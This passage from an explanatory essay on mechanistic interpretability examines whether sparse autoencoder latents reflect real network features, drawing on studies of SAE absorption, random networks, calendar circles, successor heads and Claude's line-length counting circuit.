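The SAE's cost is its squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. With a latent for each fruit, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λ*k*. With a single latent for fruit, the SAE loses all the specific parts, so the cost is α²*k* + λ. The general latent is at least as cheap when

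λ ≥ α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

Suppose α is 0.5, so that α² is 0.25, and the penalty is 0.4:

| Fruits active at once | Cost of specific latents | Cost of one general latent | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Specific |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Specific |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.15 | General |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.40 | General |

The network represents the fruits in the same way in every row. For three fruits, the threshold is 0.375, so a penalty of 0.3 would favour specific latents and a penalty of 0.4 favours the general one. An SAE that reports "fruit" therefore hasn't shown that the network lacks separate features for apples and pears. (Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.)

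When only one member of the family is active, the specific latent gives a lower loss at any penalty strength. With "the" in mathematics and "the" in cooking, usually only one is active, because a given "the" rarely belongs to both contexts. So if the SAE has enough latents for each context to have its own, the penalty doesn't favor a general "the" latent, and increasing the penalty won't change that.

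The formula follows from simple algebra, but its relevance to real SAEs is less certain. In simulations, the predicted threshold was within 5.3% of the observed one in all 30 settings, though this test mostly compared the same two quantities on random samples. SAEs trained on simulated data matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In a test on Pythia-160m that they had specified in advance, Zhang and colleagues predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41.

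They then developed a different measure based on the latents' directions, and finalized it before testing it on new families of words. The correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, both in the predicted direction. The SAEs in this test use a fixed number of active latents instead of a penalty, and the measure uses the size of the whole family, while the formula uses the number of members active at once. The results suggest that SAEs treat real word families in a systematic way, but they don't confirm the exact threshold.

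### SAEs on networks with random weights

If an SAE can create features, it might find plausible ones in a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random network:

- the model as it was before any training
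- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the original weights
- the same, but with the trained weights that convert tokens to and from activations left in place

As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even repeats of the same word had different inputs. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

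To score the SAEs, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it. The model then saw texts with some tokens highlighted and judged from the explanation whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgements.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, which may be why Bricken and colleagues found a difference in their one-layer network. The SAE also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well.

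One explanation is that text is already sparse before it enters the network, since each position contains only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zero values and *D* gives the direction for each entry. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves *z* just as sparse, so an SAE can still find it. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes made their inputs look even sparser.

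The study did find one measure that separated the networks. For each latent, let *q*ₜ be the share of its activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy

−Σ *q*ₜ log₂ *q*ₜ

is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and 3 if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, which suggests that later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, it stayed low. Their latents tended to fire on single words, such as "trainers", "small" and "tasks", which are easy to explain and therefore score well.

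This measure doesn't help much with "the" in mathematics, because a latent that fires only on that "the" has an entropy of 0, just like one that fires on every "the". Checking whether the latent picks out a sensible subset of the instances of its word could distinguish them. In the shuffled network of Bricken and colleagues, some latents responded to single words, but the latents that responded to parts of a context made no obvious sense. This makes it more likely that a coherent latent for "the" in mathematics reflects something learned, although an SAE could still have combined a learned feature for mathematics with the word "the".

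SAEs find many single-token latents in trained networks too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of latents in an SAE for GPT-2's eighth layer could each be activated by a single token. A minority of latents didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings. The blog post version of *Tokenized SAEs* attributes this pattern to the training data, where short common sequences occur far more often than any particular wider context. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SAEs that learn to reconstruct one token's activation at a time.

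To address this, *Tokenized SAEs* gives each token a fixed vector from a lookup table and lets the latents describe the rest, which in effect builds part of a compositional code into the tool. In GPT-2, training to the same quality was about eight times as fast. Much of what the latents would otherwise reconstruct therefore seems to be the current word alone, so a hundred latents for "the" may not be a hundred things the network learned.

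### Agreement between separate runs

If the latents were accidents of one SAE's training, they shouldn't appear again in another. Bricken and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and trained a separate SAE on each. They matched each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second whose activations on the same texts correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

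So a typical latent is more reproducible than a typical neuron, but half the latents have matches weaker than the median of 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weakest matches may come from different ways of splitting the same features. Zhang and colleagues, citing Leask and colleagues, note that separately trained SAEs can decompose the same activations inconsistently. One run might have separate latents for "the" in algebra and "the" in geometry, while another has a single latent for both. In that case, it would be unwise to try to explain why training rewarded exactly the features in either list.

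Agreement isn't proof either, because the same tool can make the same mistake twice. In Nanda's replication, more than half the latents rarely fired, and nearly all of those detected the same direction. He found that direction again with a different random seed and took this as a sign that it reflected something true about the network, but couldn't work out what it meant. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that recurring features could still come from the SAE's training, if that training consistently produces them.

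### Directions that the network protects from noise

Another approach is to look for directions that the network processes differently from others. Theory predicts that a network that computes with features in superposition must suppress the interference between them while letting real signals through. If the network suppresses noise differently along certain directions, those directions matter to its computation, regardless of which features an SAE finds.

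Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for such directions in six language models. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measured how much the activations near the end of the network changed. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond some point the effect grew quickly. They compared how far they had to rotate the activation towards one direction, another direction, and a mixture of the two.

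Let *a* and *b* be the pushes needed along each direction alone. For a mixture, let *x* and *y* be the parts of the push along the two directions when it reaches the same effect. They fitted the rule

(*x*/*a*)^*p* + (*y*/*b*)^*p* = 1.

If *p* is 2, the network responds to mixtures much as it does to the original directions, so the original directions aren't special. If *p* is larger than 2, a mixture needs a bigger push. An equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as either direction alone.

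They got *p* = 2.40 for a direction for wealth and one for gender in Gemma-2-9B. If the network were equally sensitive to both, the formula implies that an equal mixture of the two would need a push about 6% larger than either direction alone. This effect is modest, since the largest possible difference is 41%. For directions they found by comparing matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", *p* was about 2.3 across the six models. For random directions and principal components, it was about 2.

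SAE directions also had a *p* above 2, though lower than for the matched prompts. This is evidence that some SAE directions are special to the network, and not just convenient for compressing its activations. In a toy network with known features, *p* fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true ones, so the lower values might mean that SAE directions are slightly off. The SAE test covered only the 33 most active latents in one layer of one model.

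In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had a stronger effect on the model's output. A strong effect alone is therefore a poor way to decide which of two SAEs has found the right features.

The same measurement could be applied to "the" in mathematics. Researchers would need directions for "the", for mathematics and for the pair. If the network uses a compositional code, the pair is a mixture, and the network should be less sensitive to its direction than to the other two. If the network uses a local code, it should be especially sensitive to the pair's direction too. But that direction could still have formed late in training from parts that were already useful, as the German trigrams did, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement on copies of the network saved earlier in training to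 find out when the network became especially sensitive to it.

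## Feature families in images, calendars and word statistics

Features often come in families, such as one for each day of the week or one for each angle of a curve. Features learned one at a time can form a family so neat that it looks like the output of a single computation, if they follow similar patterns in the data. Curve detectors in an image network are a clear example.

### Curves at every angle

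InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a group of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. Cammarata and colleagues found in 2020 that as a curve rotates, activity passes from one of these neurons to the next, as Gorton (2024) describes in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. Olah and colleagues documented many such families in the same year as Cammarata's finding. The weights leading into one curve detector are also roughly a rotated copy of those leading into another. Researchers call this equivariance, meaning that a change to the input, such as a rotation, changes the activations in a simple and predictable way.

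InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. A curve at the top left and the same curve at the bottom right therefore activate the same detector, much as OthelloGPT uses the same weights at every turn. The designers built in this sharing across positions but not across rotations, so the detector for curves that open upwards has separate weights from the detector for curves that open to the left.

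The two sets of weights probably match because photographs contain curves at every angle, and a curve is about as informative at one angle as at another. Suppose that rotating every training image by 45° left the training set as a whole unchanged. The best weights for a detector at 0°, rotated by 45°, would then be the best weights for a detector at 45°. The saving *s*ᵢ and the cost *c* from earlier would be the same at every angle, so if one detector was worth learning, its rotated copies would be too.

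The curve detectors are a real family in that they do analogous jobs, and anyone who has studied one can predict the others. But no single component produces them all. They share some inputs, such as edge detectors in earlier layers, and ablating those would damage several curve detectors at once. Ablating one curve detector should leave the rest working. A network trained on images with no curves at a particular angle should also lack a detector for that angle, because no other component would supply it.

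Gorton automated the search for such families with a variant of the crosscoder, the tool that Bayazit and colleagues used to compare saved copies of a language model. A group crosscoder compares versions of an image instead. Gorton turned each image to 16 orientations and added mirror images, for 32 versions in all. The crosscoder receives the activations at one point of the original image and learns to predict the activations at the matching point in every version. Each latent therefore has a direction made of 32 blocks, and rotating the latent just means rearranging its blocks in a fixed pattern. The similarity of two latents is

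*S*ᵢⱼ = max cos(*f*ᵢ, *g*(*f*ⱼ)), taken over all 32 transformations *g*,

where *f*ᵢ is the direction of latent *i* and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Two curve detectors at different angles can have quite different directions but still score close to 1, because some rotation turns one into the other.

When Gorton used this score to map the latents from one of InceptionV1's early layers, they formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had proposed by hand. A map made with an ordinary SAE had much fuzzier boundaries. The blocks also show the symmetry of each latent. A line detector's blocks match again after half a turn, as a line does, while a curve detector's blocks match again only after a full turn.

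The clusters are visible on a map, but Gorton gives no numerical score for how well they match the known families. The similarity measure depends only on how latents respond to transformed images, not on the weights that produce those responses, so a cluster of curve detectors would look the same whether the network had learned each one separately or had one mechanism that produced them all.

### Latents that are active on the same texts

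Text has no equivalent of rotation that applies to every feature, so O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for families by checking which latents are active together. They trained SAEs on text embeddings, each a single vector that an OpenAI model produces to represent a whole text, mainly for use in search. The texts were the abstracts of 272,000 papers in astrophysics and 153,000 in machine learning. Their algorithm has six steps:

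1. Keep only the latents whose activity a language model can predict well from a short label.
2. For each pair, count the abstracts on which both are active and divide by the number on which one of them is active. Drop any link weaker than 0.1.
3. Reduce the resulting graph to a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the latent that is active more often to the one that is active less often.
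5. Start at each root, meaning a latent that no link points to, and follow the links downwards. The root is the parent of a family, and the latents below it are its other members.
6. Remove the parents, build a new tree and search again, for three rounds in all. Merge families that have more than 60% of their combined members in common.

Suppose a latent for galaxies is active on 1,000 abstracts, a latent for spiral galaxies is active on 100, and both are active on 90. The link points from galaxies to spiral galaxies and has a strength of 90/100, or 0.9. Once the algorithm removes the galaxy latent, the spiral galaxy latent might become the parent of a smaller family, with members for spiral arms and central bars.

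To score the families, GPT-4o wrote a description of each one and used it to predict which abstracts would activate that family. Across six SAEs, the median F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, was between 0.73 and 0.86. The correlation between predictions and actual activity was between 0.59 and 0.76. A typical family had five to seven members. Only 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that scored at least 0.8 on both measures.

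The families had a clearer hierarchy in astrophysics, where a child was active with its parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with another child. In machine learning the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. Latents were also active together 1.8 to 8.4 times as often within families as between them. But when O'Neill and colleagues accounted for activation strength, this ratio fell to 0.89 for one of the machine-learning SAEs, so its latents were no more closely linked within families than between them.

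Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a family shares a computation. The latents for galaxies and spiral galaxies would be active together however the embedding model computed either one, because papers about spiral galaxies are also about galaxies. The method can also miss features that do share a computation. In the earlier grid of words and contexts, the features for "the" in mathematics and "the" in cooking are almost never active on the same word, so the algorithm could group them only through a parent that is active with both. A general latent for "the" could be that parent, but absorption might stop it from firing.

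O'Neill and colleagues also changed search results by raising or lowering all the latents in a family. This shows that the latents correspond to meaningful directions in the embedding. But they made the changes after the model had produced the embedding, so the experiment doesn't show how the model computed it.

### Days on a circle

Days of the week are a small family with an obvious structure, which makes it easier to test whether the model uses a shared computation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents that had similar directions and then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the seven days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the twelve months. They argue that such a circle is one two-dimensional feature. It can't be divided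 into two independent features, because a point's horizontal position on a circle leaves at most two possible vertical positions. (An SAE nonetheless covers the circle with many latents, since describing it with two would often require both to be active at once.)

A circle would suit a shared computation well. If day number *k* is at an angle of 2π*k*/7, then moving ahead by *b* days means rotating by 2π*b*/7, whatever the starting day. A single rotation procedure could then answer every question like "What day is two days after Monday?"

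Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions about days right and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers then took the activation at the word for the day, moved its position on the circle to where another day should be, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried positions all over the disc, the answer depended on the angle.

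So a position on the circle is enough for the model to identify which day a question is about. This doesn't show whether the model then finds the answer by rotating. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right and 10 of the 144 about months, when guessing would give about 7 and 12. Helping with this arithmetic therefore can't be the reason GPT-2 has the circles.

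Llama-3.1-8B can do arithmetic with months but apparently doesn't use rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that to name the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the activation for "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from the month question into unrelated sums, the model completed them with 14, or sometimes 114, and the expected number appeared in over 60% of cases.

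The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, the two would have ended at the same point. Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines the month and the number in its 18th layer, but they found a circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25.

Llama therefore has a shared computation for addition. The same few neurons add numbers, months, days and hours, using periodic features suited to ordinary decimal numbers. The circle of months identifies the month in the question and appears again once the model has converted the sum back to a month, but the model doesn't use it to do the addition.

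### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also found that Mistral places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggests that every point on the circle stands for some moment in the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, and found something more like seven separate positions.

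They moved an activation in an early layer around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened in a late layer, which may be why earlier work suggested a continuous ring. They also measured how strongly small changes at each point affected later layers, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one centred on each day. This resembles the protection from noise that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for, although Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet fully understand what causes such regions.

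The model seems to make almost no use of the space between the days. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a text didn't make clear whether a flight left on Monday or Tuesday, the activation usually stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre.

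The seven separate positions on the ring fit either account, because there are only seven day names and even a shared procedure might produce just seven states. A continuous ring would have been hard to explain as seven separately learned items, because something would also have had to produce the positions in between. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn that concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

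### One attention head for many sequences

Some models also have attention heads that each find the next item in several kinds of sequence. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They tested eight sequences, including numbers, number words, letters, days and months. They counted a head as a successor head if it ranked the correct next item above every other item in the same sequence for more than half of the items. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

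A single head could still contain separate lookups. Its weights form a large matrix, which could map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "January" to "February" along unrelated directions. Gould and colleagues therefore examined what goes into the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. Their hypothesis was that the representation of an item is a sum,

item = position in the sequence + which sequence it is,

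so that "February" is "second" plus "month", and "Tuesday" is "second" plus "day". A head that turns "second" into "third" could then serve both.

They trained an SAE on the representations, removed one latent at a time and measured how much the probability of the next item fell. Numbers that end in the same digit tended to depend on the same latent. In each of these groups, a single latent was the most important one for 58.5% of the numbers on average. Ablating individual neurons gave a similar result, as the most important neurons tended to respond to every tenth number.

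They also tested items that had played no part in finding these patterns. A probe trained only on numbers to read the last digit gave the right position for 94 of 102 items from the other seven sequences, where guessing would get about 10. In another test, they learned to split representations into position and sequence parts without using Roman numerals. When they added the position part of "VI" to the sequence part of "Monday", the sum decoded to "Saturday", the sixth day. This worked for all the numerals from I to XII except I, V and X, which are also single letters.

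These results make it much less likely that the head uses a separate lookup for each sequence. However, the successor head didn't always produce the right next item when it received one of these assembled representations. The results also don't show how the head developed. The Roman numerals were new to the researchers' method, but Pythia had presumably seen them many times in training. The ablations concerned numbers, so they don't show that removing one part of the head would also disable months and days.

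Gould and colleagues report that successor heads help with ordinary text, such as by predicting the next number in a numbered list. The head may have formed because it helped with these common cases, and then needed little further change to produce the successors of rarer items, as the shared-computation account predicts. Alternatively, the network may have learned the common sequences separately and merged them later, much as Pythia connected its German detector to phrases it could already predict.

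### Circles from word counts

The calendar circles have an explanation that needs no such mechanism. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circles in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding assigns one vector to each word and learns these vectors only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words *i* and *j*, let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their frequencies and *P*ᵢⱼ how often they occur together. The relevant quantity is

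*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

which is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict and positive if they do so more often. In work from 2025, Karkada and colleagues had shown that an embedding with *d* dimensions learns the *d* strongest patterns in the table of all these values. Mathematicians call such patterns eigenvectors. Multiplying the table by an eigenvector gives the same eigenvector back, scaled by a number that measures its strength.

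An invented table for the four seasons shows where the circle comes from. Let *M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The table has four patterns:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The first pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't affect how they are arranged. With the next two as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order because *M* depends only on how far apart two seasons are and is higher for closer seasons.

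Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and prove that it gives the same result for longer cycles. For twelve months, the strongest pair of patterns is a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. For a sequence that doesn't repeat, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve. Both predictions agree well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models.

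A word embedding is a lookup table that stores separate numbers for each month. It has no procedure for finding the next month, so a circular arrangement of the months is not by itself evidence of such a procedure. Much as with the curve detectors, the circle arises because a symmetry in the data gives separately stored items a regular arrangement.

Each month's place in the embedding also depends on seasonal patterns it shares with other words. Karkada and colleagues set every value of *M* between two months to zero and computed the embedding again, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The rest of the vocabulary provided the information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number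 words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

With room for only 1,000 patterns, the embedding keeps those that account for the most across the whole table. These include a yearly cycle because it affects many words, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely weakens it. The cycle is worth its two dimensions because of its total benefit for all seasonal words, and the months get their positions from it. This shared representation meets the same kind of condition as a shared computation, Σ *s*ᵢ > *C*, but nothing combines inputs to produce the months.

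The theory covers word embeddings, but language models also use context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. Word-pair counts can't explain this improvement, which must come from the model's processing of the prompt.

### The first steps of training

A second line of work derives features from word counts in transformers themselves, but only for the early part of training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, start with a transformer whose weights are all close to zero. It gives every word in its vocabulary *V* nearly the same probability, 1/|*V*|. The first step of gradient descent changes the weight that links word *i* to the prediction of word *j* in proportion to

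*B*ᵢⱼ = *P*(*i*) × (*P*(*j* | *i*) − 1/|*V*|),

where *P*(*j* | *i*) is how often *j* comes directly after *i*. The weight grows if *j* follows *i* more often than a random word would. The factor *P*(*i*) means that links from common words grow faster, so at this stage each link develops at a rate set by its own statistics. This is close to the individual-selection account, applied to pairs of words.

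Other weights depend on combinations of such tables. One table records which words tend to occur earlier in the same text, and another records which words are interchangeable because they follow the same words. In TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, "happy" is most interchangeable with words such as "sad", "excited" and "scared". Days of the week, which often follow "on", would presumably form a group in the same way. A transformer can therefore begin to represent words as a family before it has any procedure that applies to the whole family.

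The theory also predicts that the model learns links between adjacent words first and selective attention last. After *s* small training steps, the output weights have grown roughly in proportion to *s*, those that carry information between positions in proportion to *s*², and those that determine where the model attends in proportion to *s*⁴.

Im and colleagues compared the weights these formulas predict with those of a three-layer, attention-only transformer with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a low learning rate, the predicted and actual weights had a cosine similarity above 0.998 throughout training. At a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the level of random guessing, to 5.35. The network was still a poor predictor, so the result applies only to early training.

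In Pythia-1.4B, a full language model, the relationships between words also matched the theory closely early in training. The match then weakened as training went on, starting in the earlier layers. Word counts may therefore explain how a feature family starts but not how it later changes. For instance, the model's successor head could have formed later from representations that started out as simple associations.

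### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Word statistics and shared mechanisms explain different parts of the evidence on calendars:

| Observation | Word statistics | A shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Months form a circle in word embeddings | Explain it | Not needed |
| GPT-2 has the circles but can't do calendar arithmetic | Explain it | Doesn't explain it |
| The circle improves when context shows that "May" is a month | Don't explain it | Possible, but any use of context might do |
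| Copying from "6+8=" makes Llama answer "February" | Don't explain it | Explains it |
| A probe trained on numbers reads the positions of months and days | Might explain part of it, since dates pair months with numbers | Explains it |

In ordinary text, both explanations of the circle predict the same order, because consecutive months have similar weather. The most direct way to separate them would be to train a model on text about twelve invented months, arranged in one order by weather and another by date. The text would mention snow and beaches according to the first order, and a few sentences would state which month comes next in the second. The circle should follow the weather if word statistics shape it, or the dates if it develops because the model needs it to find the next month. The result of removing the values between pairs of months suggests that it would follow the weather.

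Experimenters could test the successor head by withholding combinations from the training data. For example, they could remove every passage in which Friday follows Thursday, including abbreviations and lists, but keep both words in other passages. A model with a shared mechanism might still predict Friday after Thursday if it had learned from other passages that Thursday is the fourth day and Friday the fifth. The circle of days couldn't show whether the model has such a mechanism, because the circle would probably still appear with or without one.

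Pythia's saved copies allow a check that needs no new training. If the head developed as one mechanism, it should begin to advance numbers, months and days at about the same time, even though numbers are far more common in text. If it began with numbers and added months and days much later, researchers could check whether it handled them using the positions it already used for numbers or at first used separate lookups.

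## Counting characters in a line of text

The days of the week take up seven separate positions in Llama's activations, so the model could have learned them one at a time. A count of the characters in a line is harder to explain that way, because the activations pass through every value in order. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts these characters and uses the count to predict line breaks.

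Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. When the next word would go past the limit, a newline (the character that ends a line) comes first. To predict the newline, a model needs the length of the current line, the document's usual line width and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these directly, because each token arrives as an ID number that doesn't show how many characters the token has.

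In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, so it fits. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a newline. Claude gets both cases right. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

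Word statistics can't supply this count, though they can place the months on a circle. "Called" can occur 10 characters into a line or 140, so a lookup table with one entry per word can't store its position. The model has to compute the position from the tokens since the last newline.

### Ten latents on one curve

Gurnee and colleagues began with a crosscoder of 10 million latents and found ten that respond to position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and two latents are active for most counts.

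They then averaged Claude's early-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance between them. Reconstructing the activations from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. (A linear probe could also read the count from a single direction, with an *R*² of 0.985. That result alone would have suggested a straight line.)

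The same activations can therefore be described as ten features or as one variable that moves along a curve. When the latents centred on 45 and 55 are equally active, the activation lies about halfway between their directions, which represents a count of about 50. If the first latent strengthens and the second weakens, the activation moves back towards 45. Both descriptions are accurate, but Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten-feature description carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple object into many interacting pieces.

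In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain why an SAE might split a curve into pieces. A small group of latents can span the space around the curve, with the same latents active at every point, or many latents can tile the curve, each covering one stretch. For Claude's character count, spanning would take about six active latents at a time and tiling takes two or three, so a sparsity penalty favours tiling. In real SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, with some stretches divided more finely than necessary and others covered several times.

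They also point out that several tilings can describe one curve equally well. Gurnee and colleagues are more confident about their tiling. They found that crosscoders of three sizes gave latents with very similar ranges, and they call the tiling canonical, perhaps because the start of the line gives it a fixed anchor. But the agreement could come partly from using the same method each time. There was also some feature splitting. Three latents covered roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active near the line's end.

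### Why the curve bends

Researchers call a curve or surface of this kind a representation manifold. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general theory of them. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two, such as dates and the number of days between them. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The second is that, for values a short distance *d* apart, the cosine of the angle between their directions depends only on *d*:

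cos = *g*(*d*²),

where *g* is 1 at zero and falls as *d* grows. Two vectors of length 1 with this cosine are √(2 − 2*g*(*d*²)) apart. For small *d*, that is about √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*, where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* at zero. Adding up many small steps gives

length along the manifold = √(−2*g*′(0)) × length of the path through the values.

However much the curve twists, distances measured along it match distances between the values, up to a change of units.

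For dates in an OpenAI text embedding, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. The fit improved to 0.99 when Modell and colleagues measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year GPT-2 came out. They chose that scale after the plain one failed, so the improved fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

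Their theory also suggests why a single number might take up several dimensions. If a model stored the count along a straight line, a weighted sum of its activations could only rise or fall steadily with the count. For the next layer to respond most strongly at around 45, the counts must lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues add that six dimensions are a compromise for representing the counts precisely. Keeping 150 counts equally far apart on a straight line would make the activations for long lines of text enormous, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use far too much space.

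The compromise has a side effect called ringing. Directions for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite ways, and those for counts still further apart become slightly similar again. Keeping only the strongest eigenvectors of an ideal similarity table, with high values only near the diagonal, produces the same pattern. So two latents for distant ranges may have similar directions because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate, rather than because the ranges have anything in common in the text.

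Modell and colleagues conjecture that SAE latents trace such manifolds, and that this causes much of the feature splitting researchers observe. But as with the circle of months, the shape alone doesn't show how a model produces it. The attention heads that build and use the curve provide stronger evidence about line breaks.

### Adding up the tokens

Five heads in Claude's first layer roughly estimate the character count. Each head initially puts all its attention on the last newline. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. The attention left on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains, and the head corrects this estimate for whether the tokens are long or short.

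One of these heads attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, during which it raises the signal for counts of 5 to 20 characters and lowers it for 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline completely, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers the estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

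The first-layer heads each write almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only in the sum of their outputs. Second-layer heads do something similar but can also use the first layer's estimate. The *R*² for predicting the count is 0.93 with the five first-layer heads and 0.97 with eleven heads from both layers.

### Comparing the count with the width

Claude seems to measure the line width in a similar way, partly using other heads. It stores the length of each finished line at the newline that ends it. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare the current count with that length.

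A head decides where to attend by taking inner products, after its weights have transformed the activations. In a simplified version, the model stores a count *i* and a width *k* as points on a circle, with 2° for each character. If the head's weights rotate the count forward by five characters, its attention score for the newline is

cos(2° × (*i* + 5 − *k*)).

At 45 characters in a 50-character line, the score is cos 0° = 1, its maximum. At 75 characters in a 150-character line, it is cos 140° = −0.77. The same rotation works for every width on the circle. If the model had stored each count as a single number, the score would be a multiple of *i* × *k*. This product is 2,250 in the first case and 11,250 in the second, so the head would respond more strongly in the middle of a long line than near the end of a short one.

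The real boundary heads do much the same with the more complicated curve. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its weights, the cosine is almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

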